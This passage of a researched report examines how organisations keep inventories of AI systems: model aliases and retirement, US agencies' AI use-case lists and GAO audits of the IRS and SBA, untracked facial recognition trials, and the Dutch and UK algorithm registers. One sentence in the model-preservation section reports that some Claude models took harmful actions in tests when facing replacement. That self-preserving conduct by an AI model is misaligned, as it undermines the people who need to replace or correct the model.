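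Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias. Abraham and Bucknall give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias, but according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, that name identifies a fixed version, while the similar `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. It can be just as hard to tell which names a shutdown notice covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether a notice for a dated version of GPT-5 mini also covered the general name. OpenAI's current schedule lists both names.

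*LLM Code Smells* (2026) classifies reliance on an alias as a software flaw, because nobody can tie a past result to a particular version. A fixed name solves this, but the application will fail on the shutdown date if nobody updates it. A fixed name is still better for an inventory, since the company can record the shutdown date in advance. An alias may not prevent the failure either, because a provider can retire it along with the version behind it.

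Administrators may have to choose the fixed name themselves. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the short names `opus`, `sonnet` and `haiku` point to the latest versions by default. Anthropic advises organizations that run Claude Code through another company's cloud to set specific versions at the start.

Anthropic keeps a model's weights (its trained parameters) constant under each fixed name, but it may change the safety filters and other software around the model, which can slightly alter the results. Outsiders can sometimes detect changes by repeatedly sending the same request and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of this kind on 189 services from 10 providers. Over about four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can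 download.

An inventory entry should therefore include the exact name the application calls, the version behind it if the provider discloses one, and the date somebody last checked.

### Retired models that still exist

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it deploys for "significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again. It cites the needs of users and researchers, the possibility that models have welfare, and safety, because some Claude models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement.

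A retired Claude model therefore still exists, whereas Knight should have deleted Power Peg completely. Anthropic defines a retired model as one that is no longer available for use, but Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, is an exception. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paying users can still choose the model in the Claude app and developers can request it through the API. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date.

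An AI company can keep a retired model's weights without repeating Knight's mistake. Power Peg sat on servers connected to the market, and one flag was enough to activate it. Stored weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto suitable computers and runs them, so the risk depends on who can do that and whether anyone would notice. For each retired model, the company's inventory should show who can still use it, where its weights are, and who may run it again.

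Anthropic's promise about internal models also depends on good records. A model that the public never used doesn't appear on any public retirement schedule, so Anthropic can preserve it only if its own staff know that it was in significant use.

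## The US government's inventories of its AI uses

The US government discloses much more about its AI inventories than bank supervisors, who rarely publish what they find missing from a bank's inventory. Civilian agencies post yearly lists of their AI uses, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reports on the errors it finds in those lists. GAO has found uses that agencies listed years late or not at all, and one agency that published no list until March 2026.

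### From an executive order to a yearly list

In December 2020, President Trump issued Executive Order 13960, which first required agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones. A council of the agencies' chief information officers issued the first instructions in October 2021. Congress put this requirement into law in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act, which also requires agencies to share their lists with each other and the public. The Act's reporting requirement runs through 2027, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026).

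The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, now issues the inventory instructions, which have no end date. In April 2025 OMB replaced a Biden-era memo with its current one, M-25-21. Agencies must still list their AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version, as GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) explains.

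### What agencies must report

The inventories list AI by use case. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. This includes AI supplied by contractors and AI inside other software. An agency that is unsure whether to include a use should list it.

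Some uses need more detail than others, and some need no entry at all:

| Kind of use | Example | What the agency must report |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses, including planned ones and pilots | A chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions | A separate entry |
| High-impact uses | A system whose output largely decides who receives a benefit | A separate entry, with nine extra fields once it is fully deployed |
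| 20 common uses | Drafting documents, writing code, unlocking a phone by face | One line for the whole agency |
| Retired uses | A fraud model the agency has stopped using | One more entry, marked as retired, in the next inventory |
| Basic and applied research | A study of a new forecasting technique | Nothing, unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency, already influences decisions about people, or has approval to move into operations |
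| National security systems and intelligence agencies | Software that analyzes intercepted messages | Nothing |

The Defense Department is also exempt but keeps a count. Its officials told GAO that it had 378 AI uses as of February 2026 (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026).

An agency may leave a use off its public list if disclosure would conflict with the law or government policy, but it must still report the use to OMB. It may not withhold a use to avoid embarrassment or to hide a violation of law. The public lists resemble the algorithm registers that the Netherlands and the United Kingdom publish, but an agency's internal list can be much longer than its public one.

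The high-impact label determines how much an agency must record about an AI use. In 2024, the stricter rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety. They now cover AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 uses had lost their stricter label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, says this can be hard to determine because such systems usually inform a human who then decides. She argues in FedScoop's *Disclosed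 government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision at all.

OMB asks agencies for the vendor's name, a contact address and the date a use began, but not for the model's name or version. When OpenAI is about to shut down GPT-5, an agency that uses it for six tasks therefore can't identify them from its OMB entries alone, unless the descriptions happen to name the model.

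### How the yearly request reaches an office

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, is part of the Treasury, so a request from OMB passes through several hands before it reaches the people who use AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS, makes it possible to follow the 2025 request:

1. In June, OMB published the reporting instructions.
2. In August, the IRS's AI governance team asked the whole agency for new and updated entries.
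3. The owner of each use, a leader in the business unit responsible for it, submitted a form, with a written guide to each field.
4. The governance team collected the entries for the Treasury's inventory.
5. The Treasury published its inventory in January 2026, after OMB had extended the deadline because of a government shutdown.

IRS policy also requires owners to submit a new AI use as soon as managers approve resources for it, without waiting for the yearly request. Both processes rely on owners to report their uses, so owners have to know that a tool contains AI and that the rules apply to it. GAO found IRS staff who did not know one or the other.

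### Audits of what agencies had listed

GAO's first large audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), looked mainly at whether 23 large civilian agencies had properly filled in the entries in their fiscal year 2022 inventories. Three agencies reported no AI. The other 20 listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only about 200 were in operation.

GAO compared the entries with the official instructions and found complete information at 5 of the 20 agencies. Some inventories omitted a use's stage of development or whether the agency could release the entry to the public. Two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that the 15 agencies with errors correct their inventories.

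An agency could pass this check and still have left most of its uses off the list.

Some agencies have since improved. The Department of Homeland Security offered its 2023 inventory as proof that it had fixed the problems, but GAO found that gaps remained. In February 2026, GAO found the required information in the department's latest inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Brookings found that, across the government, more than 85% of the high-impact uses agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some required information about managing risks.

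In July 2025 GAO published a study of growth in federal agencies' AI use. It chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported using generative AI and examined the inventories of 11, leaving out the Defense Department. It asked the agencies which of their inventory entries used generative AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer in time, so GAO classified the department's entries itself.

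| At the 11 agencies | 2023 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI uses | 571 | 1,110 | 94% |
| Generative AI uses | 32 | 282 | Almost nine times as many |

For the second row, GAO selected agencies that already reported generative AI, so its use may have grown more slowly in the rest of the government. Of the 282 generative AI uses, 159 were still proposed, in development or being purchased.

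The totals also depended on definitions. The Department of Energy and NASA both reported fewer uses in 2024 than in 2023. Officials at both said this was because the instructions defined research and development more clearly.

### Errors in the tax service's inventory

GAO's audit of the IRS, which ran from April 2024 to March 2026, went much further. The auditors tested the inventory for empty fields, duplicates and inconsistent dates, and compared the business units named in entries with those in technical documents. They also looked for AI uses missing from the inventory by reading documents, including some from GAO's other audits of the IRS, and interviewing the responsible officials.

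The IRS had listed 10 uses in August 2022. By June 2025 its internal inventory had 126 active ones, 77 of them still in development. The public could see only a small part of it:

| IRS uses in June 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Active uses on the internal list | 126 |
| Marked as sensitive | 46 |
| Exempt as research | 10 |
| Both sensitive and exempt research | 9 |
| Available for publication | 61 |
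| Of those 61, individually listed by the Treasury in January 2026 | 25 |

IRS officials said that the Treasury or the owners of some uses had asked to withhold them from the public list. Others may have ended in the meantime. The public list included about one in five of the uses on the internal list.

The internal list also had problems. GAO found 62 entries with at least one fault, roughly four in ten if the total includes the 23 entries for retired or paused uses. More than a quarter of the active entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. Nearly 10% of all entries did not give the use's status or stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether it was running. At least 10% left out a business unit that was involved.

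In the fall of 2024, the IRS was using deployment dates from the inventory to schedule reviews before an OMB deadline. Some of the dates were wrong, and the IRS risked missing the deadline until GAO pointed out the errors.

GAO thought the IRS should have split two of its inventory entries. One covered a model that the IRS built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units now use it to choose returns at risk of breaking the tax rules. The other entry covered a tool that translates code into a newer language and a chatbot that answers programmers' questions about code. IRS officials disagreed with GAO, arguing that the audit uses have a similar goal and that the two programming tools belong to the same scenario.

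The IRS's reading is defensible because OMB's definition is also based on scenarios, but GAO has the better case on the audit model. Selecting returns for research has different consequences from selecting people for enforcement, and a single entry can't record separate risks and start dates for each. The same problem arises when a bank's leasing department uses a lending model.

### Uses missing from the tax service's inventory

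GAO also found AI uses with no inventory entry. The IRS pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. The IRS officials responsible said they had not known that ID.me used AI. After GAO raised the omission in June 2025, the IRS began adding two entries for the company's AI.

The Criminal Investigation unit had several contracted tools that gather online information to build criminal cases. None appeared in the June 2025 inventory. Officials gave GAO three explanations:

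- They knew about the IRS's rules for AI but not that the rules applied to contracted tools.
- They found OMB's 2024 instructions on commercial products unclear.
- They might have left some tools out to avoid revealing sensitive methods to people outside law enforcement.

The unit said it would submit seven more uses. If those were the only ones missing, the inventory would have been about 95% complete. But the IRS had not examined thousands of contracting documents, so nobody knows how many other uses it had missed. It could have missed many, since about 80% of the uses it had listed involved a contractor or a commercial product.

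Procurement officials warned that a keyword search of contracts would miss some AI, because a contract usually specifies the result the agency wants, not the technology. A contract for verifying identities, for example, might never mention AI. An official who had tested such a search thought it was feasible. The IRS had contract software with an AI search function, which was listed in the inventory, but in May 2025 procurement officials had no plans to use it to find AI in contracts.

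A keyword search would be a useful second source even if it missed some contracts. Asking vendors would probably catch more, and OMB has told agencies to require vendors to disclose their use of AI when appropriate. Neither method would find tools that staff use without buying, such as free trials of facial recognition software.

Staff cuts made the inventory harder to maintain. The AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025 and suspended its reviews of entries. The cuts also removed people who knew which projects were still active. The team began accepting entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit, because it preferred an incomplete entry to none. This was sensible under the circumstances, because staff can fill in blank fields later but won't know to ask about a use that has no entry.

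Besides losing transparency, the IRS duplicated some of its AI work. Its inventory listed at least six AI uses, across five business units, that extracted data from paper tax forms. Two other units had each built AI to analyze the same tax form. Officials responsible for the newer system said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the older one.

Four of GAO's eight recommendations concerned the inventory. GAO advised the IRS to:

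- check the quality of entries systematically;
- improve its written guidance, including on when a project needs several entries;
- tell staff clearly that the rules cover contracted and law enforcement AI;
- find all existing contracts that involve AI and notify the people responsible.

GAO also suggested protecting sensitive investigations by describing law enforcement tools in general terms in the main inventory and keeping the details in a separate restricted list. The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations. Its February 2026 policy explains more clearly how the rules apply to contractors and sensitive uses, though GAO said the IRS still had to communicate this to staff.

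### The Small Business Administration publishes its first list

The IRS had at least been publishing entries through the Treasury since 2022. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small companies with loans and advice, published no inventory until 2026. Its explanation changed from year to year, as GAO reported:

| Inventory year | What the SBA did | Explanation given to GAO |
|---|---|---|
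| 2021 to 2023 | Published nothing | It believed it had no AI uses to report publicly |
| 2024 | Listed 21 uses internally and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but did not | Officials could not explain; the responsible staff had left and the SBA had no records of key decisions |
| 2025 | Published an inventory on March 12, 2026, six weeks after the deadline | It had paused its AI in March 2025 and was still updating its AI policies |

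The first explanation was wrong. In 2021 the SBA had adopted a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs. Officials said they missed it because they had asked about AI only within the office of the chief information officer. A better form would not have helped, because they never sent the question to the rest of the agency.

In 2024 the SBA introduced a central form to collect AI uses from across the agency. The form seems to have worked, because the agency compiled its list of 21 uses that year. But the SBA had no written procedure for getting the list published, and after the staff who handled it left, nobody could tell GAO whether OMB had received it. The agency also changed chief information officers several times in early 2025, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

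The inventory on the SBA (2026) website is also easy to misread. It lists seven AI uses with operational dates in 2025, but officials told GAO that these were early projects with no end users and that the pause on AI was still in effect.

The 21 earlier uses may never appear on a public list. By March 2025 the SBA had paused or shut down some of them and had never deployed others. OMB counts a use as retired only if it appeared in the previous year's inventory, and the SBA published no inventory for 2024. An agency that fails to report a use one year can therefore end it the next without ever listing it publicly.

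GAO recommended that the SBA write procedures for its inventory, assign responsibility for it and document key decisions. The SBA agreed. In May 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the agency to report every year to Congress on its AI, as FedScoop reported.

### How much of the growth is new AI

OMB published the combined list for 2025 on April 14, 2026. It contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from the 1,757 reported for 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings gives the increase as 69%. The 105% figure is higher because it uses an incomplete count for 2024. Several agencies missed the 2024 deadline, and their entries later raised that year's total to 2,133, as FedScoop explained.

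About half of the 3,611 uses (1,818) were running, either fully or as pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had retired about 9% of the total, and most of the rest were still plans.

Part of the remaining 69% increase also comes from changes in reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, because it started to include research projects that it had previously left out. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the amount of AI it used had not changed in a major way. The Department of Energy's list grew by 330%, to 340 uses. That total had also risen in 2023 and fallen in 2024 as the definition of research changed, so some of the latest increase may have the same cause.

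| Agencies included | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| All except NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| All except NASA and Energy | About 2,036 | 2,846 | About 40% |

Even the 40% is probably due in part to better reporting. Brookings counted nine agencies that reported uses for the first time in 2025, and as the SBA's case shows, uses reported for the first time are not always new. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the increase was "probably both" new uses and improved reporting, "and also NASA."

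The IRS audit allows a more precise answer for one agency, because GAO recorded when each use began. The IRS inventory grew more than twelvefold, from 10 uses in 2022 to 126 in 2025, but only 84 of the 126 had started since June 2022. The other 42 were older, including two from 2008. A full internal list in mid-2022 would therefore have had at least 42 uses, so the number of uses at most tripled. The 2022 list was public and could lawfully omit sensitive uses, which explains some of the gap between 10 and 42.

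Late entries account for much of the rest. The IRS started 43 uses before August 2022 but did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022, it began work on a system to identify employees who might threaten its security, but did not list the system until June 2025. Officials attributed some delays to changing rules. In 2023, for example, agencies had to list every regression model, a basic statistical tool, however simple it was, but this was no longer required in 2024.

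Researchers could try the same calculation for the whole government, since OMB asks when each pilot or deployed use began. They would also need to follow each use from year to year, which is difficult because some agencies don't keep the required identification numbers. For example, the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. The public can't tell from those lists whether the FBI stopped using it, renamed the entry or left it out.

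The total can also leave out growth in AI use. An OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of large agencies had reported giving a major chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot to at least 10,000 employees. Much of what those employees do with it, such as drafting documents and summarizing reports, falls under the 20 common uses and is not counted in the 3,611. According to Brookings, the inventories also omit any AI used inside agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group.

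An inventory entry doesn't include how heavily people use a system. The IRS listed 13 voice bots and chatbots for taxpayers in June 2025. Taxpayers used its bots about 5 million times in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million times in the 2025 season.

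## Facial recognition that US agencies did not know their staff used

Federal inventories depend on someone reporting each AI use, and an agency is more likely to notice a tool it has paid for. Some federal investigators used facial recognition that their agencies had never bought, by opening free trial accounts or asking another police force to run a search. In 2021 GAO found that 13 of 14 agencies that used outside systems lacked complete information on which ones their staff used.

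### How GAO surveyed the agencies

GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) is based on a questionnaire emailed to 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers, all of which answered. GAO asked which facial recognition systems each agency had owned since January 2015, and whether its staff had used anyone else's between April 2018 and March 2020. Asking another organization to run a search counted as use.

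After testing the questionnaire, GAO decided to ask about two years of borrowed system use instead of five. Some agencies had warned that they kept no records of such use and could not guarantee their answers, and some staff had to answer from memory.

| Of the 42 agencies | Number |
|---|---|
| Owned a facial recognition system or used someone else's | 20 |
| Used a system owned by another organization | 17 |
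| Used a system owned outside the federal government | 15 |
| Of those 15, used facial recognition in criminal investigations | 14 |
| Of those 14, lacked complete, current information on which outside systems staff used | 13 |

The exception was Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In late 2020 it was still preparing a list of approved tools, along with log-in sheets that would let supervisors monitor their use.

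Ten agencies had used Clearview AI, which compares an uploaded photo with billions of images collected from websites. Ten agencies also told GAO they had used a company's service on a free trial. One trial, at the Postal Inspection Service, lasted about 10 months.

GAO checked the answers against contracting records, agency websites and privacy documents. It could have found a forgotten purchase this way, but probably not a forgotten free trial, so the 17 agencies that reported using other organizations' systems are best treated as a minimum. Some of the 25 that reported no such use may have had staff using these systems without knowing it.

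### An agency that first denied any use

Officials at one agency told GAO that its employees did not use non-federal systems. The agency then polled its employees and learned that they had used one to run more than 1,000 searches. GAO did not name the agency.

The first answer may well have been honest, since officials at headquarters can report only what they know about. Officials at another agency had to poll staff in its field divisions, who answered from memory. The officials told GAO they could not be sure the result was complete.

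Local police had the same problem. On April 7, 2021, a police spokesperson in Vallejo, California, said the department did not use Clearview and that its commanders knew of no past use. About two hours later, she said staff had used a free trial, according to Open Vallejo's *Vallejo police secretly tested dystopian facial recognition tool* (2021).

BuzzFeed News had obtained data on Clearview's users from an anonymous source and asked the public bodies listed in it whether their employees had used the software. Of these, 337 confirmed it, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not respond. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed that the data was authentic, so a denial could mean that the data was wrong or that the organization did not know its employees had used the software.

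Reason (2021) wrote that some organizations, such as the New York City police, appeared to be claiming ignorance to hide a deeper relationship with Clearview. Better tracking helps an agency find out what its staff use, but it won't make the agency disclose what it already knows.

### Why unpaid use leaves no record

GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) followed up at seven agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, including the Secret Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). Staff at those three ran roughly 7,700 searches on Clearview between October 2019 and March 2022. Headquarters officials at all three told GAO they had been unaware of the searches because staff used free trial accounts.

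When an agency buys software, a manager approves the cost, a contracting officer signs the agreement, privacy and security staff review the product, and the finance office pays the bill. Any of them can tell the people who keep the inventory. A free trial can bypass them all:

1. An investigator has a photo of an unknown suspect and hears about a facial recognition service.
2. The investigator signs up on the company's website. Clearview offered 30 free days to any police employee who said a supervisor had authorized the request, according to Reason.
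3. The investigator uploads the photo, and the service returns similar photos with links to the pages they came from.
4. The investigator follows the links and builds the case on other evidence.

While investigating the suspected burning of a police vehicle in Philadelphia, ATF staff uploaded images of a suspect to a facial recognition service. One possible match led to a social media profile with a phone number. ATF obtained a warrant for the phone's location data, which placed the suspect at the scene, and the suspect later confessed. By the end of such a case, the warrant and the confession matter more than the search, so an investigator could easily leave the service's name out of the file.

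A search by another police force is even harder to trace:

| Source for an inventory | After a purchase | After a free trial | After a search by another force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | Payments to the vendor | Nothing | Nothing |
| Contracts | A signed contract | Nothing, or terms accepted online | Nothing, unless the two have a formal agreement |
| Privacy and security reviews | A review before use | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
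| The vendor's records | The agency's account | The investigator's account | The other force's account |
| The agency's web logs | Visits to the service | Visits, if made on the agency's network | Perhaps an email to the other force |
| Staff memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The US Park Police once asked a state agency to help identify a dead person found in a park, and the state agency ran the search on a free trial of a facial recognition service that neither agency had bought. But the FBI had signed agreements with certain states for searches of their systems, which gave it an initial list of outside systems.

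The Justice and Homeland Security departments required a privacy review when an agency planned to design, develop or buy a system that handles personal information. ATF, the DEA and the Secret Service did not do this review for Clearview. At first, ATF's headquarters did not know that its staff were sending photos to the company.

Agencies can also have poor records of the services they buy. None of the seven agencies met all the privacy requirements that GAO examined. The FBI was already using two services that help find trafficking victims, Thorn's Spotlight and Marinus Analytics' Traffic Jam, when both added facial recognition in 2018. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reviewed a service called IntelCenter before using it, but the review did not mention facial recognition. CBP officials said staff used the service mainly for news alerts. An inventory built from contracts could list all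 three products without recording that they included facial recognition.

Some agencies also thought tracking was someone else's responsibility. The IRS's Criminal Investigation division told GAO it did not track the systems because it did not own them. The Postal Inspection Service said a system's owner was responsible for governing its use. But each owner can see only the searches on its own system, so only the agency can compile a full list of the systems its staff use.

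### What the vendors could see

A free trial leaves a record with the company that provides it. GAO compared Clearview's search records with training records at Homeland Security Investigations, a part of ICE, and found that 15 of the 106 staff who used Clearview had run searches before completing the required training, although officials had said they knew of no such cases.

The US Marshals Service asked Clearview to suspend the accounts of staff who no longer used or needed them. Active accounts fell from 103 to three, and the three remaining users now run searches on behalf of their colleagues.

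An agency can use a vendor's account list as a second source, because it doesn't depend on what staff remember or choose to report. But the agency has to know which vendors to ask, and the vendors' records may be incomplete. Marinus Analytics did not count searches, and Thorn kept only the date of the latest search for each photo. CBP could not provide a count for either of the services it used, so the seven agencies' total of about 63,000 searches in two and a half years, or 69 a day, is an undercount.

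### What the agencies have changed

In 2021 GAO recommended that each of the 13 agencies track which non-federal systems its employees use, then assess the risks of those systems. None told GAO that tracking would be infeasible, though six did not comment on the question.

By March 2026, GAO had marked 17 of the 26 recommendations as implemented and four as no longer valid, leaving five open. Eleven of the 13 agencies had a way to track use, but their methods differ in what they can miss:

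| Method | Agencies | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff record each use | Secret Service, Postal Inspection Service, Capitol Police, criminal investigators at the Food and Drug Administration | Searches that staff don't record |
| Staff get approval first | Marshals Service, Park Police, IRS Criminal Investigation, Bureau of Diplomatic Security | Staff who don't ask |
| Staff notify the privacy office | CBP | Staff who don't notify it |
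| One office tracks systems as staff arrange to buy them | FBI | Free trials and searches by other forces |
| One approved service with two licensed users | Fish and Wildlife Service | Other services used without permission |
| None yet | ATF, DEA | Any use |

The Secret Service's method fits the original problem well, because it requires staff to record the name and owner of any partner's system they use. The FBI's 2022 directive fits less well, because a free trial may not count as a purchase. All of these methods still rely mainly on staff to follow the rules.

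ATF and the DEA have banned free trials but have not set up the tracking that a December 2023 interim Justice Department policy requires. Both agencies told GAO that the department had put its final policy on hold and that they were waiting for direction. ATF also works with state and local police who may use facial recognition in joint investigations, so a ban on its own staff's trials doesn't cover every search made for its cases.

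The fifth open recommendation concerns risk assessment at the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, which protects US diplomats. GAO accepted the bureau's new policy as a tracking method but is still checking whether it will capture facial recognition systems.

GAO marked four recommendations on risk assessment as no longer valid because the agencies said they had stopped using outside systems. The evidence that they stopped varies. The Fish and Wildlife Service closed all its accounts and ended its subscription. The Capitol Police cited a log that showed no use, but the log would also be empty if staff ran searches without recording them.

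The Interior Department shows why such assurances need checking. By May 2024, it had recommended a moratorium on facial recognition and received assurances that none of its law enforcement branches were using the technology. One branch, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, had reported no use in GAO's original survey. In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that Clearview had been operating at the bureau months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases. The bureau may have started after 2024 with permission, and it may have paid for the earlier use. Even so, anyone who used the notice to date the bureau's first use of Clearview would be wrong by months.

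Agencies have also carried out seven of the ten recommendations in the 2023 follow-up. The three still open concern privacy. GAO last updated the status of the two for the Justice Department in January 2026 and the one for Homeland Security in June 2025.

A rule for one technology may not help an agency track others. IRS Criminal Investigation has required approval for every use of facial recognition since December 2022, yet in June 2025 several of its other AI tools for investigations were missing from the IRS's inventory.

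### Chatbots opened in a browser

A public employee can start using a free chatbot as easily as an investigator could start a Clearview trial, and with as little trace in the agency's contracts and bills. The 66% figure for unauthorized AI use in *Governing at Machine Speed* covers more than chatbots and isn't specific to government, so it is only a rough guide to how many public employees use unapproved chatbots.

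Vendor records are less useful for finding out which staff use chatbots. Clearview offered its trials to police employees, so it had reason to ask where a user worked, but almost anyone can use a chatbot. If a benefits officer signs up with a personal email address, the provider may have no way to connect the account to the agency, and the agency has no right to a list of its employees' private accounts.

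Agencies also can't copy the Marshals Service and have three people run every request, because thousands of employees may want help with drafting or summarizing. They can instead give everyone an approved chatbot, and most large agencies have already given one to thousands of employees. Having an approved chatbot gives staff less reason to use a private account, though some may still prefer a chatbot they know from home or one with fewer restrictions.

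GAO asked the 13 agencies to track which facial recognition systems their employees used, not every search. An agency could likewise list the chatbots its staff use. Recording each use, as the Secret Service does for its facial recognition searches, would be impractical for a tool that someone might consult 30 times a day.

To make that list, the agency could combine its web logs with an anonymous survey. Suppose an agency has 5,000 employees, and its logs show that 1,200 of them visited an unapproved chatbot last month. It also surveys 400 employees chosen at random, and 160 say they used one for work that month. That is 40%, or about 2,000 people across the agency, with a margin of error of roughly 240. So probably at least 560 to 1,040 people used a chatbot in ways the logs did not record, such as on their own phones. The gap would be larger if some of the 1,200 visited for reasons unrelated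 to work, or if some employees hid their use in the survey.

The survey can also ask which chatbots people use and for what tasks. The answers would give the agency most of what it needs for an inventory. The agency should probably run the survey before announcing a ban on private accounts. After a ban, employees who report using them would be admitting that they broke the rules, and they may doubt that the survey is anonymous.

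## Public algorithm registers in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

The Netherlands and the United Kingdom each have a public register, a list of AI systems or algorithms that a government publishes. Both depend on public bodies to submit their own entries. In 2024, Dutch auditors asked 70 government organizations which AI systems they used or had tested. They named 433, but only 22 were in the register. The organizations knew about the other 411 but had not published them, whereas US agencies had not known that their staff used facial recognition.

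### The Dutch Algorithm Register

The Dutch government launched its Algorithm Register in 2022, after a scandal over childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, and algorithms had played a central role in picking out suspects (DutchNews, 2024).

The Dutch Algorithm Register covers more than AI. One entry is for a decision tree, a set of fixed rules that helps the healthcare inspectorate prioritize new care providers. The entry includes a description of what the algorithm does, its category, its status ("in use"), the type of impact assessment and the date of the last change.

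Organizations sort their entries into three categories:

- **A:** high-risk AI systems, as the EU AI Act defines them.
- **B:** "impactful" algorithms, which include many of those that select people for fraud checks.
- **C:** anything else the organization chooses to publish.

The Dutch government (2025) told parliament that central government organizations had agreed to publish their category A systems by the end of 2025. They have until the end of 2026 to publish algorithms that select cases for checks, according to the economics ministry's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). Municipalities and other public bodies also publish entries.

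Dutch law does not require organizations to publish entries in the register, so those that publish nothing face no fine. The interior ministry considered a legal duty but decided against it for now, according to *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament. Parliament has passed several motions calling for more entries, and the government reports to it every year on central government's progress, so an organization that publishes nothing may still face questions from parliament.

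Each organization is responsible for its own entries. In 2025 the ministry asked the government's internal auditor, the Auditdienst Rijk, to test how accurate and complete the entries are. The Dutch government (2025) planned to send parliament the results in the second quarter of 2026, but its July 2026 letter on digital policy did not include them.

The Dutch register grew from 675 entries at the start of 2025 to 1,450 on June 5, 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), but about 140 of the country's 342 municipalities still had no entries. Amsterdam had 69 and the small municipality of Asten had 13, while the cities of Maastricht and Zwolle had none. A municipality with no entries may have nothing worth listing, keep an internal list it hasn't published, or never have checked which algorithms it uses. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens,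 reports that smaller organizations lag behind more often because they have little capacity left to manage the AI they adopt.

### The British transparency standard

The UK's scheme is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Public bodies fill in a template for each algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the records on its website. The template has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed part for experts, as Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes.

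Publication was voluntary until February 2024, when the government announced that it would become mandatory for central departments. That December it set out the details in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The requirement also applies to some arm's-length bodies (public agencies that ministers do not run directly). Broadly, it covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with the public.

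The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages other public bodies to publish too. It allows exemptions for information that could endanger health and safety, hinder law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help people game a process.

The requirement is government policy but not law. The Government Digital Service oversees the standard and works with departments to publish records. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led that work, says in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that ministerial backing did not mean teams would immediately submit records. The blogger morganhalewriter points out in *The Compliance Cut* that the government does not say what happens to a body that fails to publish.

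| Date | Published UK records |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| April 2026 | 125 |

The figure for May 2024 comes from Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which reported that 53 of the 59 records were less than a year old. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies.

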